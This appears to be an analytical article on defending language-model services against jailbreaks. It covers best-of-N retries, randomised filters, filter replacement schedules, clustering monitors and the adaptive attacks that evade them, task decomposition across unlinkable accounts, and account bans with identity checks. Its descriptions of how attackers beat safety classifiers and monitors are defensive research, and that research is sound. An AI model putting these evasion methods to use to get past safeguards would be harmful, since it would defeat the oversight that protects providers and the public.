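In MAGIC's proof, a best response can put probability only on replies with the highest score, because shifting probability from a worse reply to a better one would raise the average. A safe fallback exists, so the highest score is at least 0, and every reply the defender might give is therefore safe.

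A guarantee about the average score is weaker. Suppose that 90% of the time a defender answers a prompt with a helpful, safe reply, which scores 1, and 10% of the time with an unsafe reply, which scores −1. The average score is 0.8, well above 0, but an attacker who sends the prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

A Nash equilibrium rules out unsafe replies to any prompt the attacker sometimes sends, because the defender would gain by refusing. But if the attacker never sends a prompt, the defender gains nothing by fixing the reply to it. The attacker also has no reason to start sending that prompt if the defender's average score on it is at least as high as on the prompts the attacker already sends. A real jailbreaker cares about getting one unsafe reply, so the prompt would still be useful to him. Subgame perfection rules out these unsafe replies too, because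 it requires the defender to reply optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

Both theorems define "safe" by the score, so scoring errors carry over into the guarantee. An ordinary model also can't satisfy the MAGIC condition exactly at temperatures above 0, because the sampling formula gives every token some probability. Every possible reply is therefore in the support unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. Liu and colleagues trained at temperature 1 but ran their safety tests at 0, where repeated sampling would reveal almost nothing about the less likely replies.

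### Best-of-N sampling

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who sends many random variations of a request and keeps the first reply that works. They found that the success rate kept rising with the number of variations, regularly enough to extrapolate. They found no significant relationship between the variations that worked and the content of the requests. An attacker using this method learns little from a failure but can keep trying without that information.

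Repeating a request unchanged can eventually produce a harmful reply. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open-weight model, at the default temperature of a popular program for running such models. When each request was sent once, an automated judge counted none of the replies as harmful. When each was sent 100 times, the judge found at least one harmful reply for half the requests.

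Testing this many replies also gives the judge many chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless replies would find at least one false success in 100 attempts for 39% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues informally checked by hand and put the true figure at about 42%, so judging errors probably don't explain most of the increase. They recommend that developers report how the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts.

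Recent models resist single attempts much better, but attackers' success rates still climb with repeated attempts. The published figures mostly concern prompt injection. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. When the model reasoned before acting, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. With probes that check incoming material for injected instructions, the figures dropped to 0.18% and four scenarios. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives earlier results. The last column below shows what would happen if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

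| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Measured success | With equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after MAGIC training | 43.0% | 10 | 85.4% | 99.6% |

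The first four rows are for models without extra safeguards. The last is Wen and colleagues' test of jailbreaks over several turns, in which the ten attempts use different strategies. In every row, the measured figure is lower than the one calculated by assuming that every target is equally easy to jailbreak, which is what we would expect if some targets were much easier than others. Applying the simple retry formula to an average success rate therefore overstates the danger. Even so, a success rate of 0.56% sounds far safer than repeated attempts succeeding in a third of the scenarios.

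Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation between requests. They assume that the chance of success on a single attempt follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After $N$ attempts per request, the share of requests that still haven't worked is then roughly

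$$C N^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is smaller when more requests have a chance close to zero. If $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times as many attempts cut the share of unbroken requests by a factor of 2.5.

One method used 100 attempts on each of 159 requests to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method had an error of 12 points, partly because it gives a request that has failed 100 times no chance of success. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack from a specially trained model did better than random variation on the first attempt, but random variation had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, random variation had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained attacker on 75%, according to one of the two judges.

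In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the formula. In his model, the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts, so a fixed exponent would eventually understate how many requests succeed. He fitted the model to at most 100 variations per request and found that it predicted results for up to 10,000. Most of his experiments added noise inside small open-weight models, which a chat user can't do, but he found the same overall pattern in a check that changed the text instead.

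Biroli also distinguishes new variations of a prompt from new replies to the same variation. Suppose half of all variations never work and the other half work 20% of the time. Ten replies to a single variation produce at least one success 45% of the time, while one reply to each of ten variations does so 65% of the time. If a variation never works, every reply to it fails, so a provider can't judge how much an attacker has tried from the number of queries alone.

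### Randomised defences

Sampling already makes a model unpredictable, but some defences deliberately add more randomness. SmoothLLM, for example, randomly alters copies of each prompt. Wen and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B against several attacks.

| Attack | Without SmoothLLM | With SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, which adds an optimised string | 43.9% | 20.0% |
| PAIR, in which a model rewrites the prompt | 44.4% | 30.6% |
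| TAP, which searches over many rewrites | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts over generations | 47.8% | 62.2% |

Randomly altering characters in the prompt worked best against GCG, whose attack strings tend to fail when a few characters change. Attacks that disguise a request through the meaning of the text are more likely to still work after such changes. AutoDAN was more successful with the defence on than off, so adding randomness can help some attacks.

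Researchers have studied randomisation for longer in image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model this as a zero-sum game and prove that it has no Nash equilibrium if neither side randomises. The eight-filter game has the same property, because whichever filter the provider fixes, the attacker does best with the family it leaves open, and the provider then does better by switching to a filter that stops that family.

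Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any deterministic classifier, there is a randomised one that can outperform it. In their experiments, a randomised classifier kept 55% accuracy on a standard set of images under a strong attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for a classifier trained with adversarial training, a standard defence. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) proves robustness guarantees for a broader class of randomised classifiers. It notes that randomisation has worked in some contexts, although most earlier defences turned out to offer only limited protection against more sophisticated attacks.

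These gains are averages over the defender's draws. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that the same altered image may fool a randomised classifier on one draw and not on another, so it measures success across all the queries an attacker submits. By that measure, if a defence limits each attempt to a 1 in 8 chance of success, an attacker still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts.

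An attacker can also repeat a prompt to estimate its chance of getting through, which is fixed even though each result is unpredictable. If the chance is 20%, 100 repetitions will usually put his estimate within about 4 percentage points. Those 100 repetitions would cost 5 cents at the price AISI paid per query against Anthropic's classifiers. Randomising can still help if the filters have different gaps, because even the best prompt he can find will then fail most of the time, although he can send it repeatedly.

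A provider can sometimes keep the benefit of randomisation without giving attackers these retries. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a fixed classifier built from enough random draws, all made in advance, can perform nearly as well as the randomised original. In the eight-filter game, the provider could run all eight filters on every message and block whatever most of them flag. Seven of the eight would flag any attack, so no number of retries would get one through. However, running eight filters takes more compute than running one, and a provider with enough compute to run all eight would have had little reason to choose one at random.

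## Defences that watch the attacker and change

The defences described so far treat a message the same way, or at least with the same probabilities, however many came before it. A company that hosts its own model can also respond to the attacker, because probing its defences exposes him. It can notice hundreds of similar messages, close the accounts that sent them and fix the weakness the attacker was looking for. A developer can't do any of this for weights it has already published.

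### Committing to a rule

A provider that reacts in this way can still move first by committing to a rule for responding to any history of queries, rather than to one fixed filter. The earlier rule for suspending accounts is an example. Such a rule can also cover when to replace a classifier that an attacker has bypassed.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, define the difference formally. Let $x_t$ be the query at step $t$, and let 1 mean that the service rejects it. A stateless classifier $C$ uses only the current query:

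$$C(x_t) \in \{0,1\}.$$

A stateful classifier $C_s$ also uses a state $S_{t-1}$, which is a record of earlier queries. An update rule $U$ revises the record each time:

$$C_s(x_t, S_{t-1}) \in \{0,1\}, \qquad S_t = U(S_{t-1}, x_t),$$

and the record is blank before the first query arrives. The simplest example is a counter. If the state is the number of flags on an account, and the service rejects everything after the fifth, then the next message fails even if it is harmless.

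The provider chooses $C_s$ and $U$ in advance, so an attacker could know both without knowing the current state. This is a little like knowing the odds in the eight-filter game but not the draw, except that the attacker's own queries help determine the state. If nobody else's queries affected the state, he could work it out.

An attacker's knowledge can also become outdated if the defence's configuration changes, because each answer is evidence only about the configuration in use when he received it.

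Defenders do not commit to every reaction in advance. Engineers who learn of an unexpected jailbreak have to decide what to do about it, and an attacker can predict their decision only by considering what the company stands to gain or lose.

### Learning against replacement

A typical contest goes like this:

```
Attacker   probes                finds a gap         probes again
           |                     |                   |
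Time ──────┼──────────┼──────────┼───────────────────┼─────────────>
                      |                              |
Provider              detects the probing            patches
```

An attacker who finds a gap in the defences can use it only until the defender patches it. If the defender patches it before the attacker can use it, the attacker has gained nothing and has to start again.

Suppose an attack needs $T$ queries before it achieves anything, and the attacker can send $R$ queries before each filter is replaced by one with entirely different gaps. If $T$ is less than $R$, the attacker has $R - T$ queries left in each period to use what they found, or a fraction $1 - T/R$ of that period's queries. If $T$ is at least $R$, the attack never achieves anything, however many periods the attacker tries.

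The one-bit attack by Davies and colleagues needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers. For an attacker who can send ten queries per second without losing his accounts, the race would look like this:

| New filter every | Queries he can send ($R$) | Share left for using the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 432,000 | None |
| Day | 864,000 | 24% |
| Week | 6.0 million | 89% |
| 30 days | 25.9 million | 97% |

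A provider relying on replacement alone would therefore have to change the filter very often. Replacement works much better with a query limit. If each account can send 100 queries a day and the provider changes the filter every 30 days, an attacker can send only 3,000 queries per account to each filter, and needs more than 220 accounts to finish before the filter changes.

The new filter also has to be different enough. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the attacker's progress still applies after each replacement. His progress by the end of each period then approaches $R/(1-c)$, so he eventually succeeds if

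$$R > (1-c)\,T.$$

If 90% of the attacker's progress carries over to the new filter, the provider has to replace the filter every 66,000 queries instead of every 660,000. Retraining a classifier on slightly different data might not change it enough. However, Davies and colleagues report preliminary findings from Anthropic that randomly serving one of two similarly trained classifiers may help, even though each is vulnerable on its own.

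Replacing a defence at random times, instead of after every $R$ queries, makes short searches less likely to succeed but long ones more likely. If each query has a $1/R$ chance of being followed by a replacement, an attacker whose search takes $T$ queries has about an $e^{-T/R}$ chance of finishing before the next one. That chance is 61% when $T$ is half of $R$ and 14% when $T$ is twice $R$, whereas a regular schedule would always allow the shorter search and always stop the longer one.

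Some attackers succeed by chance before they have learned much. An attacker in the eight-filter game might make eight attempts, repeating any successful attack until the provider draws a new filter.

| New filter after | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 66% | 1 |
| 2 attempts | 68% | 1.5 |
| 4 attempts | 75% | 2.5 |
| 8 attempts | Certain | 4.5 |

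Replacing the filter does much more to stop an attacker from reusing a gap than to stop them from finding one. It therefore offers little protection against someone who needs only one answer.

### How long a patch takes

Developers can take weeks to patch an attack. Davies and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their attack at least six weeks before publishing it. Both companies reproduced it and were still working on countermeasures at publication. An attacker sending ten queries per second would have needed less than a day to complete the search that the attack requires. Anthropic's early tests suggested that training classifiers on strings from the attack may help them detect new ones.

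A provider also can't react to attacks on a part of the service it isn't watching. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to those platforms.

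The most drastic response is to switch the model off. According to Crosman (2026, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*), Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, after a government order that cited a jailbreaking risk Anthropic called minimal. Withdrawing a model cuts off every attacker who relies on the service, along with every honest customer.

### Grouping similar queries

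A provider can react sooner if it recognises an attack while the attacker is still searching for a prompt that works. Automated attacks usually involve sending many variations of one message, so the provider can detect them by comparing messages, even if each message looks acceptable on its own.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind for a related problem, in which attackers divide a hacking task among several accounts. The monitor represents each conversation as a list of numbers and clusters similar conversations. When a cluster looks suspicious, a language model examines its conversations together.

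They hid attacks in simulated traffic and compared this monitor with one that judges each conversation separately.

| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The clustering monitor was better in both settings and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. But Brown and colleagues found that its advantage narrows as honest traffic grows very large, and a real service may have far more than 100 honest conversations for each malicious one.

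Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with a full view of how it worked, including its suspicion scores and clusters. They found that rewording an attack could scatter it over several clusters, so Brown and colleagues changed the design. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people reused variations of the same attack after switching to a new user ID.

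### The test by Sabolić and colleagues

In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues tested this design against automated searches for jailbreaks. They chose 35 harmful requests, mostly ones that were hard to jailbreak, from HarmBench, a standard test set. The attacker learned only whether the defence had blocked each query. The defender saw a stream of messages but not which account had sent each one.

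In their version, a first classifier judges each message separately. Once a cluster contains five different messages, a second classifier judges them as a group. If it finds the group harmful, the service blocks every later message in that cluster. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the defence let through the complete harmful request. They didn't test whether a model would have answered it.

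| | One-bit attack by Davies and colleagues | PAIR, in which a model rewrites the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Query limit per request | 250,000 | 9,600 |
| Success against the first classifier alone | 77% | 80% |
| Success with clustering | 0% | 9% |
| With clustering, after adapting to avoid being grouped | 97% | 100% |
| With clustering, after adapting to mislead the second classifier | 100% | 100% |

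Clustering defeated the original attacks by depriving the attacker of feedback. Once the service blocks a cluster, every similar message gets the same refusal, so the attacker can keep sending queries but can no longer tell whether a change is an improvement.

The adapted attacks kept getting that information. They even did better than the original attacks had without clustering, probably because the adaptations also made the first classifier less likely to block a message.

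### What the attacker had to know

Sabolić and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the general structure of the defence from public sources but can't see its settings or current state. But in their main test of the attack that avoids grouping, the attacker planned his queries with a private copy of the clustering system that used the defender's settings and embedding model (which turns a message into numbers).

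They then took this knowledge away piece by piece.

| What the attacker got wrong or didn't know | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% |
| The embedding model (three substitutes) | 89–91% |
| How similar messages must be to share a cluster | 77–100%, depending on the guess |
| How many messages trigger a review | 100% for every guess but one, which failed on a single request |

The last two rows come from a smaller test with 13 requests. The attacker evidently didn't need to know the exact rule, because a rough imitation kept his queries from being grouped together. He also beat a second defence 94% of the time, although it grouped messages by a summary and by a classifier's internal representation as well as by their text.

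The defender can adapt too. The researchers improved PAIR without designing it to evade the clusters, and its success rate rose to about 26%, or 49% with ten times as many queries. They then rewrote the first classifier's instructions, and the improved PAIR's success rate fell to zero on 15 requests. The attack that avoids grouping still succeeded 87% of the time.

These results may not carry over to the strongest deployed systems. The classifiers were general-purpose models following written instructions, not models trained for the task, and only one of the 35 requests concerned chemical or biological weapons. The defender also had no account information, so it couldn't ban anyone. Withholding this information was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of clustering, but it removed one of a hosted provider's main advantages.

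### Honest users in the wrong cluster

Even without an attack, Sabolić and colleagues' clustering defence blocked 3.5% of honest messages, ten times as many as the first classifier alone. They expect a higher rate in practice because they had removed borderline messages from the honest traffic. By comparison, Anthropic's deployed classifiers refused less than 0.1% of real traffic.

An attacker can also raise the rate of false refusals on purpose by getting the service to block clusters that honest people use. The researchers raised it by about 5 percentage points this way with 250 queries, or 0.1% of all traffic. A vandal might do this to cause disruption, and a jailbreaker might hope that complaints would force the provider to relax the defence. A stateless classifier doesn't have this weakness, because one person's messages can't affect how it treats another's.

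Detecting one attacker across many accounts also intrudes on users' privacy, because the provider has to store and compare information about everyone's conversations. The second defence that Sabolić and colleagues tested reduces this intrusion somewhat, because the model that judges each cluster receives summaries instead of the original messages.

### Tasks made of harmless pieces

Clustering works best when the messages in an attack resemble one another. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who divides a forbidden task into requests that honest people also make, sends them from accounts the provider can't connect, and combines the answers elsewhere. The provider sees the same traffic whether the answers go to one person or to several, so even a perfect analysis of the messages can't tell the two cases apart.

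The provider's chances then depend on how honest users behave. If they keep using the same accounts while the attacker opens new ones, the provider can be stricter with newcomers. If honest users also arrive on new accounts, it has to treat everyone alike. In one of Sun and colleagues' calculations, 91 forbidden tasks split into a total of 365 pieces, and each piece is also requested by one honest user. To stop every task, the provider must block at least one piece of each task, so it refuses at least 91 of the 365 honest requests, or about 25%.

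Retries remove even the advantage of being strict with newcomers. If a task has $n$ pieces, and each attempt to get a piece has an independent chance $r$ of success, then with $k$ attempts per piece the attacker completes the task with probability

$$\left[1-(1-r)^k\right]^n.$$

With four pieces and $r = 1/2$, an attacker succeeds 6% of the time with one attempt per piece, 88% with five and 99.6% with ten. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who learned from being blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

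The attacker learns from these exchanges what gets through, but the provider doesn't find out whether it blocked an attacker or an honest user. Sun and colleagues conclude that the provider needs something beyond the messages, such as a reliable way to link accounts or a real cost for opening new ones.

### Bans and identity checks

A provider can use account enforcement to monitor attackers and change its defences in response. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may respond to a serious violation by disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop the user from opening new ones. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). That total covers many kinds of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it doesn't show how many jailbreakers the company caught.

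Banning accounts does little if new ones are free, but identity checks make them harder to get. OpenAI requires organisations that want its newest models through the API to present a representative's official identity document, as heise online's *AI access only with verification* reports. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026). If the attack on GPT-5's classifier needed 80,000 verified accounts, using the earlier estimate, the attacker would need documents from 80,000 people, or almost 20,000 years with a single document. The attacker might buy verified accounts, but these would presumably cost much more than $1 each.

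Checks can be stricter for sensitive uses. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives security researchers abilities that it restricts on ordinary accounts. Applicants must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, as banks require, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, and OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. Approved users therefore have more to lose from a ban, so the threat of one is more likely to deter them from misuse.

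These checks place a heavy burden on honest users. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that some users must provide a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Another company, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal. In October 2026, users complained that Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026).

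It is hard to tell how many bans are mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals against Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. Successful appeals amount to about 0.4% of all bans, but many people with a good case may never have appealed, and others may have appealed and lost.

Enforcement also costs the provider money. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This gives a provider some reason to be lenient, so attackers might doubt a threat of bans if they never see one carried out. However, a ban is obvious to the person who receives it, unlike hidden monitoring.

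A ban can also come after the attacker has received a harmful answer, though it may still prevent further requests. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes users who received step-by-step guides before OpenAI suspended their accounts.

### Whether attackers can learn the rule

The case for stateful defences rests partly on secrecy. An attacker can't download the state of a live service, which depends on other people's messages and changes constantly. Attackers who study their own copy may therefore plan for a state that the live service has already left or was never in.

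But the attacker may not need to know the state. He may need only a rough idea of the update rule, so that he can keep his own queries from changing the state in ways that hurt him. Sabolić and colleagues' results support this, at least for clustering. Their success rates come from runs without honest traffic, but in a separate test, adding between 5 and 50 honest messages per attack message made little difference to how many clusters the attack created. The paper also cites an earlier attack in image classification that defeated stateful detectors by probing them to learn how different its queries had to be.

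A provider that discovers such an attack can change the rule, and the attacker then has to adapt again. In the smaller test of wrong guesses about when a review happens, the adapted attack typically needed between 1,100 and 1,900 queries. At ten queries per second, that takes about two or three minutes, far less than any provider needs to design a new rule. A better classifier would probably force the attacker to send many more queries.

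Bans could slow an attacker who has learned the clustering rule, even if the rule doesn't change. If the first classifier flagged half of his 1,900 queries and the provider closed each account after five flags, he would need 190 accounts. That would hardly hinder someone who can open accounts for free, but someone who needs a different person's passport for each one probably couldn't continue. Against this attacker, how hard it is to get a new identity is therefore likely to matter more than the secrecy of the state.
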